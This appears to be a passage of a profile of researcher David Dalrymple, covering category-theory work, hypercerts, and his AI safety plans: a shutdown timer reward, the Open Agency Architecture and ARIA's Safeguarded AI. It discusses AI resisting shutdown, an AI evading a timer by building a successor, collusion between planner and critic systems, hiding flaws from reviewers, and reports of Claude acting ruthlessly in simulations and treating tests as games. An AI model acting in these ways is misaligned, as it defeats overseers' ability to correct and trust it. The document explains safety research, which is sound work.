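Neural networks complicate this picture because information also flows backward during training. In a simple example, two functions are chained together, and each multiplies its input by an adjustable parameter, *s* = 2 for the first and *t* = 3 for the second. The input is 1, the correct output is 5, and the error is half the squared difference between the actual and correct outputs.

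- **Forward:** The first function computes 2 × 1 = 2 and passes it on. The second computes 3 × 2 = 6, which is too high by 1.
- **Backward:** The second function receives the feedback 1, which is the slope of the error with respect to its output. It multiplies this by its input to get the slope for its own parameter, 2 × 1 = 2. It also multiplies the feedback by its parameter and passes the result, 3 × 1 = 3, back to the first function. The first function then finds the slope for its parameter, 1 × 3 = 3.
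- **Update:** Each parameter moves a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.01, *s* becomes 1.97 and *t* becomes 2.98. The output falls from 6 to about 5.87, which is closer to 5.

Each function used only its own input, its own parameter and the feedback it received, regardless of what the other function was. *Backprop as Functor* (Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras, 2017) showed that this holds in general, so that composing trainable parts gives another trainable part. It also noted that these parts closely resemble "open games", which are pieces of a game that mathematicians can join together. *From open learners to open games* (Hedges, 2019) described the connection as treating each parameter as though a different player controlled it.

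Dalrymple's *Dioptics* (2019) aims to define one structure for both learners and players. Each part has an input side, an output side and a third side for its parameters or strategy, and information flows both ways on all three.

| | Learner | Player in a game |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Data | An observation |
| Behaves according to | Parameters | A strategy |
| Sends forward | A prediction | A move |
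| Receives back | The slope of the error | A payoff |
| Uses feedback to find | Better parameters | Whether another strategy would pay more |

A player needs more feedback than a learner, which needs only the slope at the values it actually used. The player must know what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Suppose a supplier sets a price and a shop then decides how much to order. At £5 the shop orders ten items, so the supplier earns £50. To know whether £5 is its best price, the supplier must know how many items the shop would have ordered at £8. If the shop would have ordered four, the supplier would have earned only £32 and has no reason to switch. Dalrymple pointed out that classical game theory assumes players know how others would have responded. In Dalrymple's version, they hear this from later players, who might not tell the truth.

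*Dioptics* proved little. Dalrymple called it work in progress and labelled its main new claims conjectures, including the claim that the new structures form a category at all. It also had known problems. The version for games did not handle players side by side properly, because asking what would happen if two players both changed their moves doesn't split neatly into a separate question for each. The theory also required smooth functions, which excluded the rectified linear unit, one of the most common components of neural networks. An appendix began to formalise the work in Coq, a program for checking proofs, but covered only preliminaries. Dalrymple's CV lists no later version.

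Dalrymple seems to have been right that learners and games share a structure, but other researchers did most of the work of establishing it. *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) proposed a framework for processes that interact in both directions with an environment and with a controller, which can be a training algorithm or a group of players. The framework is therefore similar in scope to Dalrymple's, and the paper cites *Dioptics*. *Diegetic representation of feedback in open games* (Capucci, 2022) showed that feedback in games can be treated as a form of the backward pass used in machine learning, with one difference that accounts for the distinctive behaviour of non-cooperative games. Two works from 2024, *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* and *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning*, also cite *Dioptics*.

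### Hypercerts

According to the CV, Dalrymple also invented hypercerts, a mechanism for funding public goods such as open-source software, which people can use whether or not they help pay for it. A hypercert is a digital certificate on a blockchain that records who did a piece of work, what they did and when. Dalrymple presented the idea at a New York conference in 2022.

The certificate lets funders pay for results after seeing them. Suppose some programmers need £10,000 to improve a free software library. An investor gives them the money in return for the certificate. Two years later, a charity sees that thousands of hospitals rely on the library and buys the certificate for £30,000. The investor makes a £20,000 profit for picking a successful project, and the charity avoids having to predict which project will succeed. If the library had failed, the investor would have lost the £10,000.

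A common objection to such "impact markets" is that a certificate's price cannot fall below zero, however much harm a project does. A project with an equal chance of doing £1 million of good or £3 million of harm does £1 million of harm on average. But its certificate is worth £500,000 on average to an investor, who shares in the good outcome and owes nothing for the bad one. Funders could refuse to reward projects that were reckless from the start, even those that turned out well, but this deters investors only if they expect funders to stick to it. The market also needs funders who reliably pay afterwards. Protocol Labs has described impact funding as underdeveloped, especially for work whose benefits are uncertain but could be large.

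### Links to AI safety

Dalrymple was already involved in AI safety while at Protocol Labs. According to the company's biography of Dalrymple, they often visited the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI and worked there on questions about artificial superintelligence. In December 2022, while still at Protocol Labs and holding the Oxford fellowship, they published the Open Agency Architecture, a plan for safe AI.

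In the 2017 Filecoin white paper, Protocol Labs also said that it intended to formally verify both the descriptions of its protocols and the software that runs them, and warned that this would be "hard, long-term work". Benet and Greco wrote the paper, so it shows that Dalrymple's colleagues valued formal verification, but not that his own interest in it began there.

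## How did Dalrymple come to propose a formal plan for safe AI at Oxford?

In April 2012, ten years before publishing the Open Agency Architecture, Dalrymple wrote on LessWrong while working on Nemaload, "I'm just not worried about AI risk." They had already heard most of the arguments and gave two main reasons for rejecting them.

One of Dalrymple's arguments was that intelligence cannot be separated from goals. He argued that a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, a common example among people who worry about AI, could not stay ahead for long. To get smarter, it would have to create modified versions of itself and see what they came up with, but a modified version might abandon the goal and only pretend to keep it. The safest course would be to stop experimenting, but then rivals that kept experimenting would overtake it.

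This argument assumes that the machine can't check its successors' goals. If it could prove that a successor kept the same goal, it could improve itself without the risk. The argument also gives people little reason to feel safe, because the rivals that overtake the paperclip machine might not be designed to protect people either.

That bothered Dalrymple less than it would have bothered most people, because Dalrymple valued technological progress for its own sake. They were "not partisan enough to prioritize human values over the Darwinian imperative", and thought it wrong to hold back progress to preserve the human status quo. They hoped a machine civilisation would replace humanity gradually and without a war. Dalrymple admitted to being heavily biased, and said that learning more about intelligence might change their mind.

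### What changed Dalrymple's mind

In his CV, Dalrymple sums up his 2015 summer fellowship at MIRI as "Caught up on AI safety" and mentions research at MIRI workshops over the next two years, but he doesn't say whether any of this persuaded him.

Dalrymple gave a different explanation in a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. They had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* at age eight, and for the next 10 or 15 years expected very intelligent machines to be very wise. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that Google DeepMind announced in 2017, shook this belief. The original AlphaGo had learned from a huge number of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with none and became the stronger player. This suggested to Dalrymple that an AI that had learned nothing from people could also become better at destructive tasks, and do a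 lot of damage before a more humanlike AI could defend against it.

The fellowship probably helped by making the arguments familiar, but according to the 2026 account, Dalrymple began to take them really seriously two years later. That account may be slightly oversimplified, because it leaves out an earlier worry. In 2012 Dalrymple said they had been "somewhat worried" about AI before studying intelligence in depth.

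### From moral truth to safety engineering

Dalrymple joined Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2021 to work on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true. If moral truths exist, an AI might be able to discover and act on them. According to a short biography, Dalrymple wanted a model of how people should reason about what they ought to do, comparable to Bayesian updating, a mathematical rule for how beliefs should change in response to evidence.

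The project stalled because, as Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution, they never found a measure of error that would push an AI towards wisdom during training. They therefore returned to the question of how to contain an AI that nobody could trust.

Dalrymple set out this more modest goal in *Threat Model*, a December 2022 post. He asked how to build an AI that would help to "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating worse risks of its own. The acute risk period is the time when somebody could build an AI that causes a permanent catastrophe. The AI would not need to share all human values, but the main AI developers would need to find it attractive enough to adopt voluntarily.

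Dalrymple also made a deliberately pessimistic assumption about training. If two possible AI systems would behave equally well on every training example, but one would cause a catastrophe in unfamiliar situations, Dalrymple assumed that training would produce the catastrophic one. Good test results are not enough under this assumption, so developers need guarantees that also hold outside the training data.

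### A timer for AI systems

One such guarantee concerned shutdown. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had observed that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so even a robot with a harmless task has a reason to resist being switched off. In another 2022 post, Dalrymple showed that a reward that depends on the time can remove much of this incentive.

Suppose a laundry robot can earn between 0 and 1 point a minute for ten minutes, and loses 1,000 points if it is still running afterwards. A plan with a 2% chance of staying on would cost it 20 points on average, which is more than the 10 points it could ever earn from laundry. The best plan must therefore keep that chance to 1% or less. In general, if the penalty is *C* times the most that the robot's total reward for the task can vary, an optimal robot shuts down with a probability of at least

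1 − 1/*C*

as long as some plan is certain to shut it down. In the example, *C* is 100.

The guarantee applies only to a robot that maximises its reward, and a trained robot may have learned to do something else. The researcher John Wentworth also pointed out that the robot might build a longer-lasting AI and promise its future services to anyone who helped with the laundry now. Dalrymple accepted this, and added that an AI with enough time to save the world would also have enough time to take it over. A timer could therefore be only part of a larger plan.

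### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple published that plan on 20 December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It has six main steps:

1. **Build a world model.** AI systems turn existing scientific knowledge into a formal model. People review the changes, much as programmers review each other's code, until they collectively understand the whole model.
2. **Find out what people want.** Other AI systems help stakeholders to write their preferences in the language of the model. Some look for outcomes that meet every requirement so far but that people would hate, which reveals what is missing.
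3. **Search for a policy.** A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The developers train candidates by trial and error inside the world model.
4. **Verify it.** A program tries to prove that the policy stays within the safety limits, and sends any failures it finds back to the training process.
5. **Let people decide.** An algorithm proposes a compromise that nobody could improve for one stakeholder without making it worse for another. The stakeholders compare it with what would happen if they did nothing, and vote.
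6. **Deploy it for a limited time.** The policy makes high-level decisions and gives short, time-limited tasks to narrower AI systems.

Dalrymple suggested that the top-level policy in the final step might run for "some number of decades". Kolly and Segerie used a week as their example in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation that Dalrymple proofread. They reported that he was optimistic about finding rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, but they warned that relying on such rules for decades could be risky.

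### Planning for the worst model in a set

Dalrymple proposed that the verifier handle scientific uncertainty with a credal set, a convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its distributions. A policy passes only if it meets the limit under every distribution in the set.

Suppose the limit on the chance of a disaster is 1%, and two scientific models disagree about two policies:

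| | Chance under model 1 | Chance under model 2 | Average, if model 1 is 90% likely | Verdict using the credal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.1% | 2% | 0.29% | Reject |
| Policy B | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.35% | Accept |

An ordinary Bayesian would give each model a probability and take the weighted average. On these figures both policies pass, and A looks slightly safer. With the credal set, A fails because its chance of disaster could be as high as 2%. Using the credal set is useful when nobody can justify the 90% figure. The verifier doesn't need to check every mixture, because a weighted average of the two models' risks can never exceed the higher one.

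Each model in the set still uses ordinary probabilities, so the policy doesn't have to guard against every freak event that physics allows. The set has to be wide enough to include the real world, but not so wide that no useful policy can pass. Kolly and Segerie pointed out that credal sets do not help with dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Four things that would have to be true

Dalrymple wrote that the plan would work if four hypotheses were true.

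**Scientific sufficiency** means people can build a world model that is accurate enough for the job and that they collectively understand. Kolly and Segerie thought it would have to cover everything from quantum chemistry upwards, though not in full detail everywhere. Dalrymple told them it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. A later reviewer of their post found this very implausible. Dalrymple had once been sceptical too, and had criticised Russell's similar ideas, arguing that no model can prove anything about the real world. By 2022 Dalrymple thought good enough models were plausible.

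**Deontic sufficiency** means that a list of rules people can understand would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Dalrymple's analogy was that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. Most of the rules would forbid the AI to cross boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. Such rules would allow the AI to prevent violence and pandemics but probably not to cure cancer, which develops inside the body.

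**Feasible model-checking** means computers can verify a powerful policy against the world model. They would use branch and bound, a method that divides the possible situations into groups and calculates a limit on how bad things could get in each. It sets aside the safe groups and divides the others again. An AI could suggest where to divide next, and a bad suggestion would waste time but would not make a false proof pass. Kolly and Segerie reported that the largest networks researchers could verify had grown from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. But for AI systems that act in an environment, verification still worked only in simple settings.

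**Time-bounded optimisation** means that developers can train capable AI systems that do not try to extend their influence beyond their time limit. Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of this one.

Dalrymple also argued that if any of the hypotheses were false, people would find out before deployment, so the plan would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for model-checking, since a failed search produces no proof, but much less so for scientific sufficiency because, as in the power grid example, a valid proof doesn't show what the world model leaves out.

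### How it differs from Drexler's model

The name came from the researcher Eric Drexler, who argued in *The Open Agency Model* that developers should not hand an important task to one AI that plans and acts in secret. He said some AI systems should propose plans, others should criticise them, and others should carry out the chosen plan in small steps under supervision. For a new factory, several systems might each propose a design, and separate critics would look for flaws before construction began.

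Dalrymple kept this division of labour but added a formal world model and a proof. Drexler's version could use systems that only "usually" do what people intend, because other systems should catch their mistakes. That works only if the critics notice the problem and do not collude with the planners. Dalrymple agreed with Drexler that a large and varied group of AI systems could make collusion very unlikely, but he thought collusion would become almost certain between two sufficiently intelligent systems without such constraints. A proof checker avoids the risk of collusion because it only applies fixed rules.

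### Objections to the plan

Nate Soares of MIRI had objected that the separate AI systems in Drexler's general approach would either be too weak to matter or include a general AI that nobody had aligned. Dalrymple replied that the powerful AI would search for a policy and the verifier would check its work against the specification. Dalrymple conceded that this sidestepped the problem of building an AI that humanity could trust forever, and called the plan a compromise for a world that was short of time.

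A commenter objected that the danger would come earlier, when AI systems had to understand the world well enough to model it. Dalrymple expected that building the model would mostly mean organising existing science, and that the inventive engineering would happen in the policy search. This answers the objection only if people can check the world model, because otherwise an untrustworthy AI could hide a flaw in it.

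Another objection is that people are bad at judging formal specifications, even ones only a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple replied that informal judgment is inconsistent too, and that laws have reduced harm by defining clearly what people must not do. Dalrymple also hoped that the right concepts would turn out to be compact, and noted that at least three people had reviewed each of Google's several billion lines of code. This shows that people can review text on this scale, but reviewed software still contains bugs. Google can fix most of them after release, whereas a mistake in this specification might be permanent.

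Others thought the plan was too ambitious. One commenter suggested starting with simulated worlds far simpler than our own, and Dalrymple agreed. Kolly and Segerie noted that the leading AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. They also worried that any AI able to build the world model would already be able to improve itself.

Dalrymple originally expected the work to take 5 to 10 years, while Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, thought 30 to 60 was more likely. In August 2023 Dalrymple called the plan "only about 30% likely to work in time".

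### From Oxford to ARIA

Dalrymple took the plan to ARIA in 2023. The programme thesis of early 2024 replaced the 2022 post, which Dalrymple now describes as "largely outdated". Dalrymple stopped using the name "Open Agency Architecture" but still considers Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture in the general sense.

The thesis kept the combination of a world model, a specification and a proof. The main change was that the new programme would start with separate applications such as electricity grids, whereas the 2022 plan led up to a single policy acting on a planetary scale. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple wrote with 16 others including Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, defined a family of approaches by the same three elements. Its definition doesn't include the 2022 plan's bargaining and voting.

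Dalrymple raised money for the idea faster than anyone produced evidence that it worked. Kolly and Segerie's 2023 roadmap had started with small experiments, including a version of the video game *Super Mario* that used credal sets. About two years later, one of the two wrote that Dalrymple had done much better than expected at winning money and support, but that the "lack of prototyping is concerning". Another commenter had studied the relevant mathematics for six months and couldn't tell what the *Super Mario* project was supposed to be.

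### Dalrymple's views in 2026

Dalrymple has since given up the assumption, present in all their work from 2022 to 2025, that governments would make every developer with enough computing power use AI safely. They told The Cognitive Revolution that this was no longer politically feasible, mainly because of reports in late 2025 that China had a huge project to make its own advanced chipmaking equipment. They also thought the tools would arrive too late to prevent dangerous AI. Dalrymple still believes the technical approach can work, but only for tasks with a single provably best answer, which they estimate account for 5% to 12% of GDP.

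Dalrymple now expects some AI systems to go rogue and many others to be trustworthy. The trustworthy ones could use Safeguarded AI's tools to prove things to each other and defend against the rest. Dalrymple puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at under 5%. According to the podcast's AI-written introduction, the figure was between 70% and 80% in 2022.

This optimism comes mostly from talking to AI models. Dalrymple had tested new models for wisdom since GPT-2, and in 2025 began to get good answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Dalrymple has returned to the idea that moral truths exist and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find them. This is close to what Dalrymple believed before AlphaGo Zero, but they can now draw on experience with real models.

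That experience is weak evidence for anyone else, and Dalrymple admits that they "can't even transfer" it. A model that had only learned to sound wise might give the same answers. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, pointed out that Claude had behaved ruthlessly in business simulations. Dalrymple blamed a training method that teaches Claude to treat tests as games, but couldn't prove it.

Labenz also worried that future models might betray their users in one in a thousand long tasks. Dalrymple replied that if 20 AI systems worked together and each had a one in 1,000 chance of turning bad on a given day, a majority would never do so. That is practically true if the failures are independent, but 20 copies of the same model could easily fail together. Dalrymple therefore wants such groups to include models from different developers.

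Dalrymple still thinks humanity is being "a little bit reckless". If they could set policy for everyone, they would pause for about 12 years, until better alignment methods had brought the risk down to about 2%.
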